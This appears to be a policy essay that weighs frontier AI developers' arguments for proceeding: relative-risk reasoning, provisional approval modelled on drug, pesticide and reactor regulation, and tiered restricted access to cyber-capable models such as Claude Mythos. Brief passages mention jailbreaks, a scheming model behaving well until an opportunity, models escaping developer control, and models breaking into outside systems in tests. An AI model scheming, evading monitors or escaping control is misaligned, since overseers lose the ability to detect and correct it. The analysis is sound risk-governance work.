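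No promise to delay applies in a close race if even one serious competitor lacks a strong safety argument. The relative-risk argument is about this situation, which may well be the usual one. If four competitors each have an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument, the chance that all four can is only 41%, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they can. A promise to delay also doesn't apply if every developer has lost its safety argument and nobody is clearly ahead.

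Anthropic's two promises to delay also don't cover models that are dangerous but not highly capable by its own definition. A model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview would trigger neither promise unless it could also automate AI research. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, since companies don't publish what their unreleased models can do, and it would then have to use its judgement.

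Anthropic has not ruled out stopping in these cases. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to improve safety even where Appendix A doesn't apply, a change it described as mostly a clarification. In November, consistent with that statement, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One rise in the share price is weak evidence of what a year-long halt in training would cost, but it counts against the view that any pause would ruin a company.

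### Karnofsky's case against promising to stop alone

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had been pushing for the change for about a year. He objected to binding promises about future models, but didn't think the models available at the time posed a high catastrophic risk.

One of his reasons is that he wanted Anthropic's risk assessors to be able to honestly report a high risk without shutting down the company. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop alone, at great cost and, he thought, with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were not that capable or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

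Karnofsky also thinks people work harder towards a goal they can reach. The old policy pushed many teams at Anthropic to make its models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) related to biological weapons, and they largely succeeded. Protection against state-backed thieves was so far out of reach that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline never came. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of goals it considers ambitious but achievable, though missing one no longer means a delay.

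Karnofsky's main argument about rivals is that they wouldn't follow if Anthropic paused. Some companies not far behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity, and it would probably help them raise money and hire. Governments wouldn't necessarily take it as a warning, because in the grey zone Anthropic couldn't prove that the danger was real, and Karnofsky thinks the company would look deluded. He also argues that a company that seems likely to win is in a better position to propose a draw.

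He does think pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, and has written a private document about them. But those circumstances depend on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence persuasive, and he doubts that anyone can write a sound rule for them in advance.

In February 2026, Karnofsky saw little political will to slow down. By September, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. This suggests that he was too pessimistic about rivals, at least about what they would say in public, but right about how hard it is to write a rule for conditions that can change so much in seven months.

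### The critics' replies

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects many of the replies. Hardly any critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once promised to. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act differently.

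Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, objected that the point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when conditions turn bad. He thinks Anthropic's staff had used the promises to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, disputed some of this but accepted that many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this deserved criticism.

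Breaking promises can weaken the relative-risk argument. A developer that says it must stay at the frontier because of its good influence needs rivals and governments to believe what it says. If breaking a promise makes them trust it less, the developer has a weaker reason to stay.

Mowshowitz's larger worry is that a company can always point to someone worse and use that as an excuse to go ahead, however great the risk. Under the 2025 footnote, a careless rival had to be at the danger threshold, or nearly there, before Anthropic could lower its safeguards. He reads the new policy as letting Anthropic cross the threshold first. He is right about a close race, but if Anthropic had a clear lead and the model were highly capable, it would have to delay.

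Other critics think the argument helps create the conditions it assumes. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter Mowshowitz quotes, says frontier developers can create political will themselves by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if the problem is that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should press much harder for regulation than it was at the time. Amodei's proposals for legislation later that year partly address this criticism, though he still opposes a general pause.

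Williams and Freund nevertheless came to accept the new policy after a rather negative first reaction. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it until it became inconvenient and then used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. But they fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing the risk reports that Anthropic offers in exchange. Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks since 2023, many of them modelled on Anthropic's.

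Jared Kaplan denied that Anthropic had made a U-turn and told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were racing ahead. That may be true, but it depends on how much of Anthropic's work its rivals would replace, and the policy contains no estimate of that.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the same framework as the foundation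 of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's current policy in that it applies only after a rival has released something dangerous. The condition about overall risk is also a real restriction. But it is not hard to keep safeguards "more protective" than a reckless rival's, and it gets easier as the rival gets more reckless.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends certain protections for the whole industry. Google's own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

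Three of the leading developers have each made some of their protections depend on what the others do. If each waits for evidence that the others will adopt a burdensome protection, they might never adopt it, even if all would be content to do so together. A single capable company outside the group could also be enough to release all three from their stricter standards.

### Who is the careful one?

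The relative-risk argument works only for a developer that is more careful than those that would replace it, but every developer can believe this of itself. Suppose there are five frontier developers, and each uses the argument on the grounds that it is more careful than the median. At most two can be right, so at least three are mistaken, though they may all be sincere.

Developers also have a strong motive to believe this argument, because it supports what their investors and most of their staff already want. The argument may still be true, but a developer's own opinion of how careful it is compared with its rivals is weak evidence, so someone else should make the comparison. Under Anthropic's policy, the company makes it. Outside review of the report is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has cut so much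 from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic can also ask for outside review voluntarily, and has done so several times.

Another weakness is that the argument sets no upper limit on risk. A developer could use it to justify a 1% risk of catastrophe if its rivals were running a 2% risk, and a 20% risk if they were running 30%. Anthropic's sentence from 2023 about other companies' models remains a good reply. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose a serious risk of death on people without their consent will not be satisfied that a competitor would have imposed a bigger one.

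### How a relative standard drifts

Risk can compound even among careful developers if each compares its new model with the last one anybody released. If each model may be up to 10% riskier than the one before, the risk could reach 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its starting level after ten releases, and 6.7 times after twenty. If the first model just met Ryan Greenblatt's target of 0.25%, the fifteenth release after it could take the risk past 1%. Four companies each releasing three models a year would make fifteen releases in fifteen months.

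This outcome can arise without anyone choosing it, because evaluators can't measure the risk of catastrophe to within 10%. A developer that honestly tries to be no worse than its rivals could exceed their risk by that much without anyone noticing. Chris Painter of METR had a similar worry about Anthropic's new policy. Mowshowitz quotes a TIME report that Painter feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old thresholds, despite their faults, were supposed to set off that alarm.

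Older industries have tried relative standards too. In France, a new railway system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. The rule is known as GAME, from the French for "overall at least equivalent". Engineers may accept a little more risk in one part of the system if they reduce it elsewhere. If they measure the total risk properly, it can only stay level or fall. They can measure it fairly well because the older railways have carried passengers for years and their accidents are on record. The authorities have also already accepted those railways' level of risk.

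An AI developer that compares itself with a rival has no accident statistics to use, because the rival's model may be only a few weeks old and the catastrophes in question have never happened. There may also be no prior judgment that the rival's risk was acceptable, and developers often make this argument because that risk is unacceptable.

American rules for medical devices are closer to the situation in AI. Under a procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer can sell many kinds of device, often without a clinical trial, after showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The older device may have reached the market the same way. Some of these chains of comparison go back to products that no regulator had assessed for safety, sold before Congress set up the system in 1976.

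The US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process clears medical devices that are substantially equivalent to earlier ones. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of one metal hip implant, DePuy's ASR XL, through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. DePuy had recalled the implant in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that the process was generally not designed to establish whether a device was safe and effective, and recommended replacing it.

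The hip implant is a notorious case, so we can't use it to judge how often devices drift this far. Most of the many thousands of devices that have gone through the procedure have caused no scandal. But the case shows how a long series of reasonable comparisons can end with a product that nobody has shown to be safe. Doctors could count the implant's failures and the manufacturer could withdraw it, but a developer might not have the chance to do the same with a model that escaped human control.

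Some parts of Anthropic's policy work against drift. Anthropic has promised to maintain its present protections against biological misuse, and copying rivals' better protections would raise its standard over time. It has also already used a fixed baseline. Its 2025 policy measured a model's help with weapons against what an attacker could have done with the online resources of 2023, so that newer AI models would not shift the comparison.

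A developer could take the same approach to its decisions to proceed. If each release is allowed to be at most 10% riskier than one fixed reference model, even the tenth release can be no more than 10% riskier than that model. The developer could keep competing with careless rivals up to that limit, but it could not use their carelessness to justify exceeding it.

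## The case for provisional approval on weaker evidence

A developer that has no convincing safety argument now might have one in a year. Provisional approval would let it use the model in the meantime. The regulator gives permission for a limited period, during which the developer monitors the model and gathers the missing evidence. If that evidence is late or inadequate, the regulator withdraws permission.

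Provisional approval lowers the standard of proof until a deadline but, unlike the relative-risk argument, keeps the same threshold for acceptable risk. American regulators have approved drugs, pesticides and a nuclear reactor in roughly this way, with very uneven results.

### Why not wait for the evidence

If a product works, waiting for proof harms the people who need it. Confirming that a new cancer drug helps typically takes about three years, and many of the patients who need it will not live that long. Similarly, a bank's security team could use a strong AI model to find flaws in the bank's software before criminals do, and each month of delay leaves those flaws unfixed.

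Some evidence also comes only from building or using the product. Justice William Brennan made this point about nuclear reactors in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), writing that engineers might solve a problem that had seemed unsolvable "perhaps in the very process of construction itself". Similarly, no test team can try everything that millions of users will try with a model.

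A time limit also reduces the exposure. If a model carries a steady 1% risk of catastrophe per year, a three-month permit carries about 0.25%. US pesticide law uses this reasoning for new active ingredients, as GAO's *EPA Should Take Steps to Improve Its Oversight of Conditional Registrations* (2013) explains. The regulator can approve a product while some studies are missing, but only if it finds that the product will do no unreasonable harm in the time it takes to produce them. Three renewals would bring the model's total risk back to about 1%, so the time limit helps only if better evidence arrives before then.

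### Cancer drugs

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has offered accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions. A company can get it based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit is real.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates the pathway's effects on patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 of them got early access to a cancer drug through the pathway. About 45% took a drug for a use in which it turned out to lengthen life, and 17% took one for a use that later lost its approval. Early access gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, or about five months per patient,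 and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion.

Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of that gain. Most patients gained little or no extra survival, but a regulator that rejected every uncertain drug would also have delayed those three. The 76,000 years include only the drugs that lengthened life, so the figure doesn't subtract any harm the others may have done.

The follow-up has been less impressive than the early access. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) reported in 2024 on a study of 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 43% of the drugs (20) had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, yet the FDA had converted 63% (29) to regular approval, so at least nine drugs got regular approval without showing such a benefit. Another 22% had left the market, and 15% were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years, according to HealthDay's *AACR*.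 One reason that conversions outnumber proven benefits is that many confirmatory trials use surrogate endpoints again.

The drugs may do better in practice than these trials suggest. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the drugs it studied in solid tumours had better outcomes than existing treatments. Three of the four researchers worked at Genentech, which makes cancer drugs, and patients who get a new drug outside a trial may differ from those who don't.

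The pathway's most notorious case is Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Two large trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed the disease, and none of the 11 outside advisers on the FDA's panel voted to accept the more favourable trial as primary evidence that it did. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, and gave Biogen about nine years to complete another trial. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 and ended the new trial before it could show whether the drug slowed the disease.

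Until 2022 the FDA had little power to prevent this. RAPS reported that Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, a senior FDA official, told a conference that when a drug met all the other criteria but the company hadn't done the study, "we couldn't say no". Withdrawing a drug was so laborious that the agency usually pleaded with the company privately, according to AgencyIQ's *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement*. Endpoints News' *CDER leaders ready to implement swifter accelerated approval withdrawal process* reported that officials still had the "long Makena accelerated approval withdrawal saga" in mind when they discussed reform. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for about four years after its confirmatory trial failed in 2019.

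Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in December 2022, according to Cooley's *FDORA Changes to the FDA Accelerated Approval Program* (2023). The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report progress every six months, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug whose trial fails, according to AIS Health's *New Law Could Make Accelerated Approval Stricter, If FDA Enforces It*. In June 2026 the cancer drug Tazverik lost two of its approved uses after a safety problem appeared in its confirmatory trial, the software vendor IntuitionLabs reports. The FDA had first approved the drug in 2020, so patients were exposed to the risk for years even though the trial detected it.

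### Pesticides and the missing studies

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can register a pesticide before it has all the required studies, and companies typically get one to four years to supply the rest. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, could not determine how often the studies arrived because the EPA had no reliable system for tracking them.

The EPA's database listed 11,205 of 16,156 pesticides, or 69%, as conditionally registered. The true number was much lower, because staff had also used the label for other things and the software couldn't remove it once a company had met its obligations. Twenty product managers each handled about 800 registrations and tracked them with spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory. GAO had pointed out the lack of a tracking system in 1986, and the EPA had replied that it was developing one.

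Two cases show how the follow-up could fail. The EPA registered a weedkiller containing foramsulfuron in 2002 on condition that the company deliver two studies of its effects on plants by December 2004. The agency noticed in 2012 that it had never received them, and it cancelled the registration the next year, after the company said it did not intend to comply. In the case of acetamiprid, an insecticide, the company submitted a honeybee study in 2001, before the EPA granted the registration, but the agency still hadn't reviewed it about ten years later.

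The EPA's own check of 544 recent registrations suggested that companies had met 96% of their obligations on time, but GAO could not verify the figure, partly because some of the paperwork was missing. In a 2014 analysis, the EPA reported that the "vast majority" of companies had submitted their data and that the agency had reviewed it. That may be right, and most of these pesticides may have been harmless, but for years nobody could have known. Officials also told GAO they could not recall a case in which the late data had led them to cancel a registration, which could mean either that the first decisions were all correct or that nobody was using the studies.

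### The Fermi 1 reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a new type of reactor, a fast breeder cooled by liquid sodium, about 35 miles from Detroit. Weeks earlier, a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety committee wrote in June that there was "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public.

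The Commission voted three to one in August to grant a construction permit. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking. According to *The PRDC Controversy*, a chapter in a history of American atomic regulation, Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety. But he thought the problems could very probably be solved and that waiting might delay an important programme. The company had to settle the remaining questions before it could operate the reactor.

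Three trade unions challenged the permit, and in 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it. Brennan's opinion held that the Commission could postpone its definitive finding on safety until it licensed the reactor to operate. The company was building at its own risk, and the Commission could not consider the money already spent when deciding whether to license the reactor. After that, the operators would have to raise the power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

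Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. Once a company has invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He added that no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that nobody is allowed to use.

The Fermi 1 reactor first sustained a chain reaction in 1963 and got its high-power licence in December 1965. In October 1966, while operators were raising the power, loose metal blocked the sodium coolant and two fuel assemblies began to melt. Radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut the reactor down. NRC's *Fermi*, a summary by the current US nuclear regulator, reports no abnormal release outside the plant. The reactor restarted three years and nine months later, and in 1972 its owner decided to close it.

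The loose metal was protective lining that had broken off a safety feature, the metal guides that engineers had added late in the design to spread out molten fuel in a meltdown (Lochbaum, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, 2016). Harvey Brooks, who chaired the safety committee's group on fast reactors, had warned in 1956 of surprises in "matters of apparently trivial detail", which an earlier prototype might have exposed.

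The staged start-up probably limited the damage, because the reactor was at only about 15% power. The monitoring worked less well. Instruments had shown unusually hot sodium leaving some fuel assemblies in June, and again in August, when the readings were 40 to 47% above the others. Staff suspected faulty sensors and restarted the reactor in October to check.

### What provisional approval needs

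Provisional approval worked best where someone could detect failures, stop the product's use, and enforce a deadline for the missing evidence. The regulator also needed the legal power and the will to withdraw approval.

| | Would anyone notice a failure? | Can someone stop its use? | Did the missing evidence arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | In a controlled trial, but seldom in one doctor's practice | Yes, though slowly before 2022 | Often after three years or more, and sometimes never |
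| Pesticides | Slowly, and it can be hard to trace to one product | Yes, but residues remain | Nobody could say in 2013 |
| Fermi 1 | Yes, if staff believed the instruments | Yes | The operating licence depended on it |
| AI model on the developer's servers | Common misuse, yes; scheming, perhaps not | Yes | Depends on the rules |
| AI model with published weights | Often not | No | Depends on the rules |

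A slow withdrawal can cancel the whole benefit of provisional approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has an 80% chance of saving 100 lives a month and a 20% chance of causing 200 deaths a month, and that a trial will show which is true after a year. Approving it now saves an expected 960 lives during that year and causes an expected 480 deaths, a net gain of 480 lives. But each month of delay in withdrawing a bad product adds another 40 expected deaths. If the regulator withdraws it a year late, the gain is gone, and after a delay as long as Makena's, approval would have caused 1,440 more expected deaths than it prevented.

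A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it almost at once, faster than any drug company could recall a drug from pharmacies. That makes hosted models good candidates for provisional approval, at least in principle. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people who have downloaded them can keep running the model even if the developer revokes its licence and deletes its own copy. A regulator could therefore allow hosted use on provisional evidence but require the full safety case before a developer publishes the weights. A good record on the developer's servers wouldn't be enough for publication, because users who have the weights can remove the safeguards that helped to produce that record.

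Developers can't always fully recall a hosted model either. A thief may have copied the weights, and rivals may have trained their own models on the outputs. Switching the model off also can't undo a cyberattack or take back instructions for a weapon. If a model might escape its developer's control, the developer may be unable to withdraw it.

The Supreme Court's two steps are hard to copy for a related reason. A half-built reactor contains no fuel, so the construction permit risked the company's money but nobody's health. AI has no equally safe construction phase, as OpenAI learned when models in internal tests broke into outside systems. Letting a developer train a model on the promise of a later safety case already exposes the public to some danger, and the momentum Douglas described will have built up by the time the developer asks for permission to release it.

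The deadline also needs adapting. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found a median of 3.1 years from accelerated approval to full approval, and 3.8 years to withdrawal for drugs that failed, but leading AI developers replace their models within months. If the duty to supply evidence ends when a model retires, a developer could go from one provisional permit to the next without completing a study. The obvious remedy is to refuse permission for the next model until the developer has supplied the evidence on the last one, though this would slow a conscientious developer whose trial takes a long time.

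### What a clean record can show

A developer might argue that using the model will supply the evidence, since each month without a disaster is a reason to trust it more. There is a statistical limit to how much additional trust a disaster-free record can justify.

If a model fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and the limit is about 3/*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

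Common harms are easy to find once a model is in use. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 1,000 relevant conversations, 3,000 such conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one example, and a popular model will reach that number quickly. But if the developer's monitors catch only a tenth of the failures, it needs ten times as many conversations for the same chance of detecting one. If the monitors are off, as Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were for some contractor work, the lack of recorded failures is not evidence of safety.

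For catastrophes, this method requires an impractically long record. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues aimed for a yearly risk below one in ten million, which would take about 30 million catastrophe-free years to demonstrate. Clymer and colleagues used a risk of 0.1% per deployment as an illustration, and even that would take about 3,000 clean deployments of equally dangerous models.

Counting conversations instead of deployments doesn't help. After a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the catastrophe rate is three per billion. At that rate, the next billion would bring three catastrophes on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. This is the worst case consistent with the record. Most people would have started with a much lower estimate, but their confidence in it has to come from something other than the record.

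Conversations aren't independent either. When one user finds a way around the safeguards, thousands can copy it the next day. A scheming model might behave well in every conversation until it had an opportunity worth taking, so its clean record would not distinguish it from a safe model.

A better use of the provisional period is to measure how often each step towards a catastrophe happens. Suppose an attack succeeds only if a user gets past the model's refusals, the filters miss it and the account checks miss it. If each happens once in 100 attempts, independently, all three happen together once in a million. Showing that directly with 95% confidence would take about three million attempts without a success, while about 300 against each barrier would be enough to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. The confidence that all three limits hold would be about 86%, by the arithmetic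 Barrett and colleagues applied to safety cases. The method fails if one trick defeats all the barriers, so testers would also have to attack them together.

Cancer drugs support the same conclusion. Patients with advanced cancer often die with or without a new drug, so doctors can't tell from their own patients whether it works. Controlled trials answered that question while the drug was on sale. For AI, the equivalents would be the experiments with planted goals described earlier and trials of how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. Provisional approval would give developers an income and a deadline while they ran these studies, but ordinary use of the model would not replace them.

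### Provisional licences for frontier models

Parts of a licensing system for AI already exist or have been proposed. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for developers to submit unreleased models to the government. Within a few weeks, officials had used it to shape the release of two of the most powerful models, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The limited release resembles the cautious first stage of a provisional licence. A complete provisional licence would also have an expiry date and a list of studies that the developer still had to complete.

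The British campaign group ControlAI has drafted a licensing scheme that covers large data centres and applications built on licensed models, and would let a regulator prohibit certain dangerous capabilities. The scheme would need little change to handle incomplete evidence, but the regulator would have to decide in advance how much evidence could be missing.

HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* (2025) sets out a detailed British model for young financial firms. According to A&O Shearman's *UK provisional licences authorisation regime*, firms could begin trading under close supervision, generally for up to 18 months, while they work towards full authorisation. The risk is tolerable largely because a start-up has few customers to harm. Frontier developers would enter such a scheme with millions of customers, so the scheme would have to limit the number and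 kind of users to keep the risk tolerable.

A developer can also make its safeguards provisional instead of its permission, keeping them until a study shows they are unnecessary. Anthropic did this with its precautionary protections for Claude Opus 4. While the study is unfinished, the safeguards inconvenience the developer somewhat, but the public is no less protected. The developer also has a reason to finish the study, which Biogen lacked while it could sell Aduhelm without finishing one.

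Under a provisional licence, the developer's incentive to produce evidence on time depends on what happens if the evidence is still ambiguous at the deadline, as the results of Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological risk were. If the licence continues until the regulator proves harm, the developer gains from every delay. If it lapses unless the regulator renews it, the developer loses revenue by delaying, and the regulator has to defend any renewal in public. Companies would press for renewal, with customers, investors and perhaps a national lead at stake. Lapse by default would therefore work only if the regulator was willing, when it granted the licence, to let it expire even for a popular model.

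## The case for restricting who may use the model

A developer can also reduce exposure to a risky model by restricting access to it. The safety argument then has to cover only the users the developer has chosen.

### Fewer users and a head start

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 10,000 would try to use a model for a serious attack. A public release to ten million users would then reach about 1,000 attackers. If access were limited to 200 organisations with 25 users each, the 5,000 users would include an average of 0.5 attackers. Vetting that turned away nine in ten attackers would reduce that average to 0.05. To do as well with a public release, safeguards would have to stop all but one in 20,000 attackers.

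The example makes vetting look slightly more effective than it would be, because criminals have more reason than most people to apply for a model with weak safeguards. But the difference in the example is so large that even mediocre vetting would help a lot.

The other reason to restrict access is to give defenders time to fix software flaws before attackers have an equally good tool for finding them. This reasoning applies better to cybersecurity than to biology, because people can't be protected from a new pathogen as quickly as software can be patched.

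### Claude Mythos, stage by stage

The best-known attempt began on 7 April 2026 with Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme that gave selected organisations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

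Anthropic held the model back because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps less cautious ones, to have similar models soon, so it wanted defenders to start work at once. It planned to release models of this class widely once it had built safeguards against their most dangerous outputs.

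On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It still knew of no developer, itself included, with safeguards good enough for general release.

One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted users can get. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answers instead. More than 95% of sessions never trigger this. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted.

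The evidence for releasing Fable 5 was substantial but incomplete. Outside testers competing for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic had been improving the safeguards for months, so the last results it needed may have arrived that week, but it did not say what had changed since 2 June.

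The US government suspended foreigners' access to both models three days after the launch, under an export-control order that it lifted at the end of June. Anthropic has kept the two families separate since then. The latest pair is Fable 5.2 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted security teams and life scientists.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What Anthropic offered in support |
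|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, to Mythos Preview | The need to repair critical software before similar models spread |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | More than 10,000 serious flaws found so far; newcomers had to meet security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5 with safeguards | Jailbreak tests by staff, reward hunters and outside testers |
| 21 August | Business security teams, to Mythos 5 inside a scanning product | Limits built into the product, and human review |
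| 6 October | Security teams and individuals who pass checks, in three tiers | Tests of what each tier blocks, and a count of 129,000 verified flaws |

Mboizi reported in *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (2026) that Anthropic required human review for the August stage. Anthropic set out the October tiers in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

Anthropic based the June expansion mainly on evidence that access was useful. It reported how many flaws its partners had found, but not whether any partner had misused the model or lost control of an account. In October it also offered evidence about the safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives the results of a 50-task cybersecurity test on Claude Opus 5.5. With ordinary public access, the safeguards blocked all 50 tasks. In the lowest of the three tiers, they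 blocked 46. In the middle tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

Those results are a good reason to offer the lowest tier widely, because its users still can't do most of the dangerous things, but the results can't justify the middle tier, where safety depends almost entirely on choosing the right users and watching what they do.

### How the restrictions fit together

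Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains the rules for each tier:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, and writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
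| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual has to show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team has to document its security programme and its testers' experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Approved organisations must also protect their accounts with measures such as multi-factor login and, in the upper two tiers, background checks.

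By default, approval covers work on the user's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to serve clients, and the clients can't give the model instructions themselves. Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It normally keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse, including attacks split into many harmless-looking requests.

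Each of these measures makes up for a weakness in another. An identity check can keep out an anonymous criminal, but it can't predict what an approved user will do next month. Monitoring can reveal a change in that user's behavior, and the purpose limits give Anthropic clear grounds to cut off access. The system is weaker where one measure is missing. For example, some customers can keep their exemption from data storage for internal work, so Anthropic has less to examine if one of them turns to crime.

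OpenAI uses similar measures. It started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Users in the highest tiers could get a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less security work, though OpenAI might limit the use of that version where it couldn't see the traffic. OpenAI released a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. By August it had divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

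OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, to a few approved customers on 5 November. In OpenAI's tests, it wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

In June the US government decided who could use GPT-5.6. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need government approval for every customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The preview opened to around 20 companies on 26 June. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Defenders can't repair much software in thirteen days, so the restriction mainly gave the government time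 to test the model.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

A head start protects people only if defenders use it to fix the flaws they find. Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) notes that the partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

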